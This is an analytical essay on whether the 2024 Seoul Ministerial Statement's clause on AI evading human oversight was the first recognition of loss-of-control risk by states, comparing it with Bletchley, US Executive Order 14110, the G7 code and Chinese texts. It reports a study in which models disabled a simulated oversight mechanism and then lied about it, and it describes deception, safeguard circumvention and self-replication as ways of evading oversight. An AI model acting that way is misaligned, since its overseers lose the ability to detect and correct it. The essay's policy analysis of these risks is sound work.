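# Was the Seoul Ministerial Statement the first state recognition of loss-of-control risk?

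## What did ministers sign in Seoul, and what is claimed about it?

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a non-binding text on artificial intelligence that ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed on 22 May 2024. It came out of the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of government meetings on advanced AI that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Much of it covers subjects governments easily agree on, such as innovation, skills, low-power chips and access for developing countries. But in one paragraph the ministers recognised that an AI system able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and they mentioned that danger alongside AI help with chemical and biological weapons.

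Because of that paragraph, the statement might count as the first time states acknowledged that people might lose control of AI. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "loss of control" means and on exactly what the ministers signed.

### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave essentially this definition in *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for policymakers, uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

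Song and colleagues distinguish two forms of loss of control. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer steer the outcome. In the active form, which includes evading oversight, AI systems work against the measures meant to contain them. People rely on oversight to notice when a system is doing something they did not want and to stop it. If a model behaves well only while its developers are testing it, they will release it without finding the fault. If it disables a monitor or gives false answers about what it has done, nobody knows that there is anything to correct. If it has already copied itself to other machines, the copies can keep running after the original is switched off. In one laboratory study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated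 oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted.

A system can, however, evade oversight without any loss of control, for example if it slips past a monitor but engineers catch and restrict it the next day. Society may also lose control without any evasion, by gradually coming to depend on obedient machines. Even for active loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that a system have the capability, tend to use it harmfully, and be deployed where it has the access to do damage.

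Definitions of loss of control vary enough to change which state recognition counts as the first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even writers who discuss the subject at length seldom start by defining control. It proposes that control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, at levels of AI far below superintelligence. This is a reasonable way to think about control, but a poor test of which state recognition came first, because almost any official worry about disruptive software could count. The narrower definition suits this question better because it gives readers something specific to look for in a text.

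### Two days, two texts

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders met by video link under President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and agreed to the Seoul Declaration. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published the summit's texts together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), says ten countries and the EU backed it. The leaders called for AI that is safe, innovative and inclusive, and in an annex they promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. They did not mention severe risks or AI evading oversight in either text, so it is a mistake to cite the Seoul Declaration for the oversight language.

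That language is in the text ministers signed the next day, after meeting in person in Seoul. The ten countries of the leaders' declaration (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed again, along with the EU. Seventeen more countries also signed: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

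China did not sign the ministers' statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), a report from the same afternoon by a regulatory news service, records that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes China as having refrained from signing the leaders' declaration, but China seems not to have been invited to the leaders' session. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a review by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting. Its absence from the ministers' statement is therefore the informative one, and it means that any "first" at Seoul belongs to a group without one of the two leading AI powers.

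The statement is not legally binding. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists it among the "voluntary outcomes" of the summits, and its wording is consistent with this, since the ministers recognise, acknowledge, affirm, encourage and plan. It contains no enforcement clause or ratification procedure. The UK Government's landing page for the document, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), promises "concrete steps", which somewhat overstates its content. But a non-binding text can still be the first joint acknowledgement of a risk by governments, which is the only sense of "first" at issue here.

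### What paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 contain

The safety section opens with a general paragraph on "the full spectrum of AI risks". The argument about severe risk starts in paragraph 1.2, where the ministers accept a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The ministers limit this role to models that are "commercially or publicly available", so the sentence doesn't cover models that companies keep for their own use.

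They then introduce "severe" without defining it. Governments, working with companies, academics and civil society, are to identify thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". Severity therefore depends on the risk a model would pose without adequate safeguards, and the level that counts as severe is still to be agreed. A model could carry a severe risk in this sense and still be safe in practice because its safeguards work. The paragraph also lists what an assessor might look at: capabilities, limitations and propensities, existing safeguards, foreseeable uses and misuses, and the deployment setting.

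The first example, in paragraph 1.3, is that severe risks could come from a model's potential capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. Diplomats already knew this subject, and the ministers could link the new concern to existing law by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

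The oversight clause opens paragraph 1.4. The ministers "further recognize that such severe risks could be posed" by a model's potential "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They name three means:

- safeguard circumvention, which is getting around the restrictions that developers build in or place around a model;
- manipulation and deception;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system copies itself and adjusts to new conditions, here "without explicit human approval or permission".

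The word "including" introduces the list, so the list is open-ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published almost two years later, also includes deception, oversight evasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation in its table of capabilities relevant to loss of control.

The phrase "such severe risks" links this paragraph to the one before it, putting an AI system that escapes its overseers in the same class as one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. I would guess that this pairing is the best evidence in the document for calling Seoul a milestone.

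However, the ministers wrote that the risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, so they did not assert that any existing model could escape oversight or would try. The weapons paragraph has the same two hedges, and nobody reads them as a sign that governments doubted the danger of nerve agents. For weapons, the ministers mentioned only capability, meaning what a system is able to do, but for oversight they added propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A human supplies the intention to use a weapon, whereas a system's own tendencies matter when it evades oversight. Song and colleagues accordingly want researchers to study how often and why AI systems use such capabilities against their developers' preferences. The ministers also joined the two terms with "or", so the clause, read literally, would cover a model that keeps trying to disable its monitor and keeps failing.

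Paragraph 1.4 cites no treaty. It ends with the ministers noting the importance of "gathering further empirical data" on the risks from highly agentic models, which can plan and act on their own. The weapons paragraph contains no similar request. In the same sentence, the ministers acknowledged the necessity of preventing misuse and misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend), and they did not make prevention conditional on gathering more data.

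### Where the "first" comes from

The UK Government's press release closing the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced two firsts, but neither was the recognition of a danger. It uses "for the first time" to describe countries agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds, and "a world first" to describe the safety commitments that 16 companies had made the day before. Evading human oversight appears in the sentence after "for the first time", as an example of what might count as severe. A hurried reader could easily apply the phrase to that example, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

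The release also simplified the clause, mentioning AI's "ability" to evade oversight but not its propensity to do so. News reports mostly did the same. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, a story from the news agency AFP, opens with the dangers of AI, "including its ability to dodge human control", and quotes the clause further down. This was the most prominent coverage of the clause, and AFP did not present the clause as new. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* led with the thresholds and then described the clause. A client summary by the law firm Freshfields gave evading oversight as one example of a severe risk. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* framed the event around the summit's official themes.

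Policy analysts paid the clause even less attention. Allen and Adamson's CSIS review highlighted the spread of national AI safety institutes and the agreement to link them in a network, but did not mention the clause. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treated the company commitments as the most significant result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quoted the ministers' statement at length, but for its pledge on thresholds. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo written ahead of the Paris summit, left the clause out of its list of early achievements from Bletchley and Seoul. In 2026, CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* described Seoul as the summit that moved on from frontier laboratories to the use of AI across the economy.

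*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, instead credits the Bletchley summit, held six months before Seoul, with recognising the challenge of keeping control of autonomous systems.

No official, scholar or journalist appears to have made, under their own name, the strong claim that Seoul was where states first recognised the risk of losing control of AI. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because people who write about summits look for new institutions and promises, and can easily miss a change in how a risk is described.

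### Four different claims

"Seoul was the first" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

1. Seoul was the first recognition of the danger by any state. A single earlier strategy, law or official paper from one government would refute this.
2. Seoul was the first recognition by a group of states. Here the counterexample has to be a joint text, but it need not use Seoul's vocabulary. The Bletchley Declaration is the obvious candidate.
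3. Seoul was the first multilateral text to name evasion of human oversight as a severe risk. A multilateral text is a document that several governments adopt, so a chair's summary, an expert report or one country's policy would not refute the claim. An earlier text would have to contain both the evasion and the severity.
4. Seoul was the first text to use the words "loss of control". This is false whatever other governments had written, because the word "control" does not occur anywhere in the ministers' statement. "Human control" was AFP's phrase.

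## How does the Seoul wording differ from the Bletchley Declaration's?

Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement contains the phrase "loss of control". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed in November 2023, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and later to preventing "misuse and issues of control" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The Seoul statement refers to systems that evade human oversight.

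A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 made this assumption. It said the Bletchley signatories saw an urgent need to understand AI risks "including loss of control", and quoted the sentence about issues of control in support. The briefing also covered Seoul, but only the leaders' declaration, so it missed the ministers' clause on evading oversight. That omission is unfortunate because the debate was about an MI5 warning that AI systems "may evade human oversight and control", which is much closer to the ministers' wording.

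| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; misalignment |
| Means named | none | safeguard circumvention; manipulation and deception; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| How grave | "substantial risks"; three sentences later, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", the same label as for help with chemical or biological weapons |
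| Hedges | risks "may arise" | risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability or propensity |
| What is to follow | shared research, and national policies that may differ | thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for before the next summit in France |

### What goes wrong, and how

An "issue of control" could range from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, treats discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. By that standard, a recruitment model that discriminates against some applicants would be an unintended issue of control relating to alignment with human intent. The Bletchley sentence is in a paragraph on frontier models, which narrows its meaning a little, but frontier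 models can be biased too.

The Seoul clause is much harder to interpret broadly than the Bletchley Declaration's wording. The ministers described a system evading human oversight, which a biased recruitment model does not do. They also named three ways a system could do this, so a tester would know roughly what to look for.

The Bletchley Declaration uses some of the same words as the Seoul statement, but with other meanings. It mentions the capability "to manipulate content or generate deceptive content", which is a concern about fake material rather than about a model misleading its developers. It also lists "appropriate human oversight" alongside fairness, ethics and privacy among the matters that need attention, without suggesting there that a system might escape the oversight.

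The Seoul statement refers to propensity as well as capabilities, while the Bletchley Declaration mentions only capabilities. The British discussion paper had already stated before Bletchley that an AI system can actively reduce human control only if it has both the disposition to do so and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The paper also reviewed early evidence of three such capabilities, namely manipulation, cyber offence, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Two of the three reappear in the Seoul clause. It is not publicly known whether the Seoul drafters worked from this paper, but the overlap is close. Most of the Seoul vocabulary was therefore available to governments before they met at Bletchley, but they adopted it jointly only six months later.

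Two points weaken the claim that the Seoul wording was new. The ministers' word "misalignment" adds little, because the Bletchley countries had already connected control problems with "alignment with human intent". The Bletchley phrase is also broader in one respect. Passive loss of control, which the discussion paper also describes, is plausibly an "issue of control", but the Seoul clause leaves it out because no AI system is resisting anyone and so none is evading oversight.

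The Bletchley Declaration therefore shows that states had jointly acknowledged a control problem before Seoul. It is only weak evidence that they had also recognized the narrower risk of systems evading their overseers, because it doesn't explicitly mention evasion.

### Does "catastrophic" cover the control problem?

In ordinary English, "catastrophic" is a stronger word than "severe", and the ministers in Seoul did not repeat it. The Bletchley countries used it in a sentence that is not about control, for harm that could be "deliberate or unintentional" and that they traced to the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. If they also meant that issues of control could be catastrophic, they described the risk as graver than the Seoul ministers did.

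There is a decent argument that control problems are included. "Deliberate or unintentional" matches "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" earlier in the same paragraph. The countries also linked the control issues to capabilities by attributing them partly to people not fully understanding what the models can do.

However, the sentence just before the one on catastrophe is about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Unintentional harm in those fields need not involve loss of control. For example, a laboratory might cause an accident by following a model's wrong advice. A government that did not take loss of control seriously could therefore have agreed to the whole paragraph with biological and cyber risks in mind.

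The inclusive reading of the Bletchley Declaration is probably better, but it is still an inference. In Seoul the ministers attached "such severe risks" directly to the evasion of oversight, which left a sceptical government no comparable way to deny the connection. Although Bletchley uses the stronger word, Seoul's firmer link matters more for a claim about what states recognised.

Readers in November 2023 mostly took "catastrophic" to refer to AI in general. The Guardian's *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reported that governments had agreed AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The declaration is narrower. It refers to harm from certain capabilities and does not mention humanity as the victim. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) saw a consensus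 on potential catastrophic harms "if safety is not made a priority". Neither piece singled out loss of control.

People who worried most about losing control of AI noticed what the Bletchley Declaration left out. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, liked the same paragraph slightly more than expected ("maybe B+") but noted that it "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover" or to human extinction. In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that the declaration neglected existential risk and wrote that "catastrophic" "will have to do", though he also thought the declaration was about as good as anyone could reasonably have expected.

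Plainer language was available. Mowshowitz quoted a joint statement in which scientists from China and Western countries had just warned of a serious risk that future AI systems "may escape human control altogether". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) presents the Bletchley sentence alongside statements from the same series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2024, participants in those dialogues wrote explicitly of "misuse and loss of control" and of existential risks. They were not negotiating on behalf of governments, and the contrast suggests how much softer the states' wording was.

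### Hedges and next steps

The two texts hedge about equally. The Bletchley Declaration says that risks "may arise", the Seoul statement says that they "could be posed", and neither asserts that any existing system was out of control. The texts differ more in how they treat gaps in understanding. The Bletchley Declaration gives poor understanding as part of the reason the issues exist, and the natural remedy for that is research. The Seoul statement also calls for more data, but it does not make prevention conditional on having it.

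The Bletchley countries had already mentioned prevention when they encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent issues of control. This request for transparency was aimed mainly at developers. The ministers in Seoul took on slightly more themselves, because they spoke of working with developers to put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for "meaningful human oversight".

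The larger change is in what governments planned to do next. At Bletchley they planned to identify and study risks of shared concern, and to build "respective risk-based policies" that could differ from country to country. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that the countries seemed to have agreed on principles but not on a roadmap for cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the next summit would bring a consensus on international standards and monitoring.

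The ministers in Seoul did not go that far. They planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it, and they aimed to have proposals ready to consider before the summit in France. This plan may help explain why the Seoul wording is more specific. A threshold has to refer to something a laboratory can test, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine, and an "issue of control" is too vague for that.

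### Who agreed to which text

Twenty-five countries and the EU adopted both texts. Brazil, China and Ireland were at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. Ireland's absence matters less than Brazil's or China's because the EU, of which Ireland is a member, signed in Seoul. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but were not in the original Bletchley group. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, five months after signing in Seoul.

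The official Bletchley page lists countries "represented" and doesn't call them signatories. But Paul Scully, then the British minister for tech and the digital economy, told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments, representing a majority of the world's population and economy, had signed the declaration.

Of the countries that signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, China matters most. The Bletchley sentence may be vague, but the United States and China both agreed to it, which is why *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* cites it as common ground. The Seoul clause is more precise, but China did not sign the statement. This does not show that China objected to the clause. The UK Government reported that China took part in that day's discussions on AI safety, and did not say why it was not a signatory. China had not abandoned the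 summit series either, since it signed the statement at the next summit, in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes.

Twenty-five countries were in both groups, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, France and Germany. They moved from "issues of control" to "evade human oversight" in just over six months. The difference in membership cannot explain the whole change, although a group without China may have found it easier to agree on a more specific text.

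### "Loss of control" on the Bletchley agenda

Governments left the phrase "loss of control" out of the Bletchley Declaration, but it appeared throughout the summit's other papers. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named misuse and "loss of control risks" as the two categories of risk the summit would concentrate on. Loss of control risks might arise with advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

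This pair closely resembles the declaration's "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It is the best evidence that the House of Lords Library was right about what the drafters had in mind. It also suggests that "loss of control" became "issues of control" between the British plan and the agreed text. The published documents do not show who wanted the change or whether anyone argued about it.

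The discussion paper, which the UK published a week before the summit, has a section headed "Loss of control". It presents the danger as serious but heavily qualifies it. According to the section, many experts consider the likelihood very low, no current system could replicate and adapt autonomously, and catastrophic loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported much of this section in a story about the summit, and introduced it by writing that people losing control over AI "were identified as a risk" at the event. A reader could easily conclude that the governments there had adopted the paper's analysis.

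Delegates did discuss loss of control on 1 November, at a roundtable which Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired. The UK's programme of 16 October, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed the session as "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The UK published a summary of this and seven other sessions on 1 November in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

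According to the summary of Teo's session, current systems are relatively easy to control because they need human prompts, generally fail at long plans and can do little in the real world. Future models will probably improve in all these respects, and might consider actions that their developers would neither anticipate nor intend. The summary says that it is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control", but that there is not enough evidence to rule out that a future system, "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, could pose an existential threat". It also raises the possibility of restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, "or potentially even a pause".

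This is considerably bolder than anything governments agreed to at Bletchley or in Seoul. It also contains Seoul's key phrase, almost word for word, half a year before Seoul. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies drew a calmer message from it in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, stressing the remarks that current systems are easy to control. He also wrote that delegates "resolved to define" a set of decisions that people should not hand to AI. The summary records only that such decisions exist and that society needs to work out how to avoid relying too much on AI.

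*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK's overall account of the two days, comes closest to a collective recognition. It records that participants recognised that potential harms from misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". Scully repeated the sentence to Parliament a week later.

The summary is still not an agreement between states. It is a statement by the United Kingdom "in their capacity as Chair", so it is one government's account of what the participants thought. There were about 150 of them, including company executives, academics and campaigners as well as ministers, and the summary does not attribute the recognition of loss-of-control risk to any particular delegation. It also records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether the Indian or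 the Chinese delegation considered loss of control pressing.

The roundtable summaries are weaker evidence still. The UK discussed their content with the session chairs, several of whom came from universities and research institutes, and published them with a note that they were not a UK government policy document. The discussion paper has a similar disclaimer, so it does not commit even Britain. The introduction to the summit is official guidance and has no such disclaimer, so it is good evidence of what one government was worried about in autumn 2023. A declaration is different from all of these because a government can refuse to join it over a single word. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU all accepted the words "issues of control".

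## Had any government said it earlier?

Yes. Almost seven months before the Seoul summit, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) listed AI evading "human control or oversight" as a serious risk, alongside help with chemical and nuclear weapons. Britain had written about the risk of misaligned AI two years before the order. Several groups of governments came close in joint texts before Seoul, but none appears to have both described AI evading its overseers and called the danger severe.

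The ministers in Seoul wrote that a model might itself be able or inclined to escape oversight, so an earlier text matches theirs only if it attributes something similar to the AI system. Much of what governments wrote in those years demanded that people stay in control of AI, which is easy to mistake for a warning that AI might escape. A hospital can require a doctor to approve every prescription a computer suggests because the computer may make mistakes or because someone should be accountable, without anyone believing that the computer will try to get around the doctor. Governments may have the same worries, or may think that some decisions belong to people.

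### 2019 to 2021

An early demand for control came in November 2019, when the states that belong to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the last principle added was about human-machine interaction and reflected growing attention to human control. The principles also cover the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons, which is a concern about misuse by people rather than loss of control.

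In June 2019 a Chinese state expert committee issued eight governance principles. In the last, the committee called for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", as DigiChina's *Translation* renders it, but didn't name any. In a 2019 white paper, TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, expressed a more specific worry that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves.

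Guidelines from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China warn that algorithms which developers cannot fully explain will lead to "a loss of control over technology", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The phrase "loss of control" appears in neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text. But it isn't clear that a government body issued the guidelines. Their warning is also about algorithms that developers don't understand, and an algorithm can be opaque without resisting its developers.

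TC260 addressed the subject again on 5 January 2021, in guidelines on the ethical security risks of AI. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European bodies, summarised the concerns as harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, and blurred responsibility. The law firm Freshfields noted that the committee recommended failsafe mechanisms, including ways for people to intervene manually. Manual intervention is a sensible precaution against almost any failure, so we can't tell from this recommendation which failures the committee had in mind.

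The British government was more direct in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, where it wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and it is non-aligned if its aims do not match theirs. The government also distinguished "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", so the first quotation cannot be read as a worry about misuse. It is not a demand for control either, because the danger comes from the system itself.

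The strategy is vaguer about what such a system would do, and its section on long-term risk does not mention deception, evading oversight or an AI copying itself. It also does not clearly state how severe the danger is. The government expected non-aligned AI to bring "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world, and separately promised to work with defence and security experts on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Readers have to connect the two statements themselves, much as readers of the Bletchley Declaration have to connect "catastrophic" with "issues of control".

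Britain's recognition of misalignment seems close enough to count as recognition of loss-of-control risk, though the two are not quite the same. If people could always correct a non-aligned general AI, it would be only an engineering problem, and a government would have little reason to put it in a national strategy as a long-term risk to the world. The passage is short, but it is enough to refute the claim that no state had recognised the danger before Seoul.

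On 25 September 2021, a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical norms for AI. The South China Morning Post quoted one aim as ensuring that AI is "always under the control of humans". The norms also covered human responsibility for AI, but CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that they set no penalties and did not explain how they would be enforced.

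The norms are good evidence that China wanted human control of AI, but not that it expected AI to evade that control. The word "always" may suggest a worry that control could fail, but people can give up control by delegating too much, or lose it through an ordinary malfunction. Chinese usage leaves the meaning open. Four years after the norms, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. In its general sense, the term covers both a system breaking its rules and people losing the ability to manage it.

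### 2023, before the Bletchley summit

In February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a non-binding call to action at a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI. That is more than twice as many as signed in Seoul. However, the conference dealt with how armed forces should use AI, so the call is a poor match for a clause about a model escaping its operators' control.

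China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, addressed the Security Council on AI in July 2023. The summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) lists human control among China's principles, along with equal access and peaceful use. Three months later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which opens with a warning that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* records that China also wanted a testing system based on levels of risk.

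The word "unpredictable" could describe the effects of AI on jobs as easily as a system that nobody can stop. The initiative is also a text by one state. It has a UN document number because Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly. Circulation does not require other governments to agree to a text.

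### Two texts on 30 October 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the United States and the G7 each published a text closer to the Seoul clause than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

President Biden's order contains a definition of "dual-use foundation models", a class of large general-purpose models. A model belongs to the class if it performs very well, or if someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might do this:

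- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses;
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what is going on.

The Seoul ministers listed the evasion of oversight beside weapons of mass destruction and gave both the same level of severity, much as the American text had. They wrote "severe" where the American text has "serious", but it would be hard to argue that this difference makes their statement the first recognition of the risk. The American text also includes the word "control", which the ministers left out. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, explained at the time that the American definition highlighted "three potential national security risks", so at least some readers saw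 the third example as a risk in its own right.

The third example seems to describe a model evading control, rather than a person. The order refers to "human control", which one would normally contrast with control by a machine. If the drafters had been thinking of people dodging supervisors, they would have had little reason to specify that the control was human. It is possible, but strained, to read the example as being about people who use AI to hide from those meant to supervise them. That reading has some support, because in the first two examples a person uses the model to do harm. The order also says that a model still counts if its safeguards try to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", which again suggests a human culprit.

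The order also differs from the Seoul statement by not mentioning propensity. Its definition depends on how well a model performs at dangerous tasks, so it would exclude a model that often tried to deceive its overseers but was bad at it.

Unlike the Seoul statement, however, the order had legal consequences. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to require companies to report on their dual-use models, including the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government defined the technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Until it issued guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had done in a few areas, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Deceptive evasion of oversight was not on this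 interim list, although it was in the definition.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation changes what the United States is committed to now, but it does not affect who recognised the danger first, because that depends on the order's 2023 signing date.

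The strongest joint precedent is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary set of 11 actions. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU welcomed the code and called on developers to commit to it. All of them later backed the Seoul statement.

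Under the first action, which concerns testing, developers are to "devote attention" to a list of risks "as appropriate", including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". This describes something an AI system does. It also resembles the Seoul ministers' later phrase about autonomous replication and adaptation, one of the three ways they thought a model might evade oversight.

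But the G7 did not connect self-replication with evasion. The ministers in Seoul specified replication "without explicit human approval or permission", whereas the G7 wording would cover even a model that copies itself because an engineer told it to. The G7 also groups self-replication with training other models, which developers may well want an AI system to do. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks include a brief explanation of how the harm might arise, but the entry on self-replication has none.

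Elsewhere in the code, the G7 wanted organisations to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". This phrase is about human misconduct, so it is not an early version of Seoul's "safeguard circumvention", despite the similar wording. The code builds on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which uses "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI.

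The G7 did not say how severe the danger of self-replication was either. The same list includes nuclear weapons, biased outputs and breaches of privacy, so an item's inclusion does not show how severe it is. The clearest indication of scale is in a separate item about chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". The code also rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but this general rule is not linked to self-replication.

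An article in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, called the list "a tacit endorsement from international leaders" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. The article also mentioned tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers had checked whether the model could set up another language model on a new server. Evaluators were already looking for this kind of ability, and the G7 may have been telling other developers to do the same.

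Seven governments and the EU had named a relevant behaviour, models copying themselves, in the code before Seoul. The magazine was partly right, because it is hard to explain why they would care about this behaviour unless somebody had worried about models escaping. But its article claimed more than the code supports. The code does not show that these governments and the EU considered the danger severe or saw copying as a way of escaping oversight. People test for a risk partly to find out whether it is real, and a government could accept this item while thinking the danger small.

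### The months before Seoul

China's standards committee, TC260, came closer to the Seoul wording in 2024, probably a few months before the summit. In security requirements for generative AI, it told service providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with models that have the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* quotes the passage. The passage attributes deception and replication, which are both in the Seoul clause, to the AI system, but it does not rate the severity of the risk.

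If the date is right, then before the ministers met, a Chinese state committee had warned Chinese industry about two of the three means of evasion listed in the Seoul statement. China's absence from the statement would then be weak evidence that Chinese officials rejected the underlying concern. However, the committee's warning was in a technical standard, which is a lower-level document than a ministerial statement and was not negotiated with other countries.

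There were few other joint texts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the 2019 OECD principles, the 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the Hiroshima process, a 2024 Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, and a few international bodies. It reports a common complaint that many such efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A text that sets out broad principles is unlikely to mention models evading their monitors.

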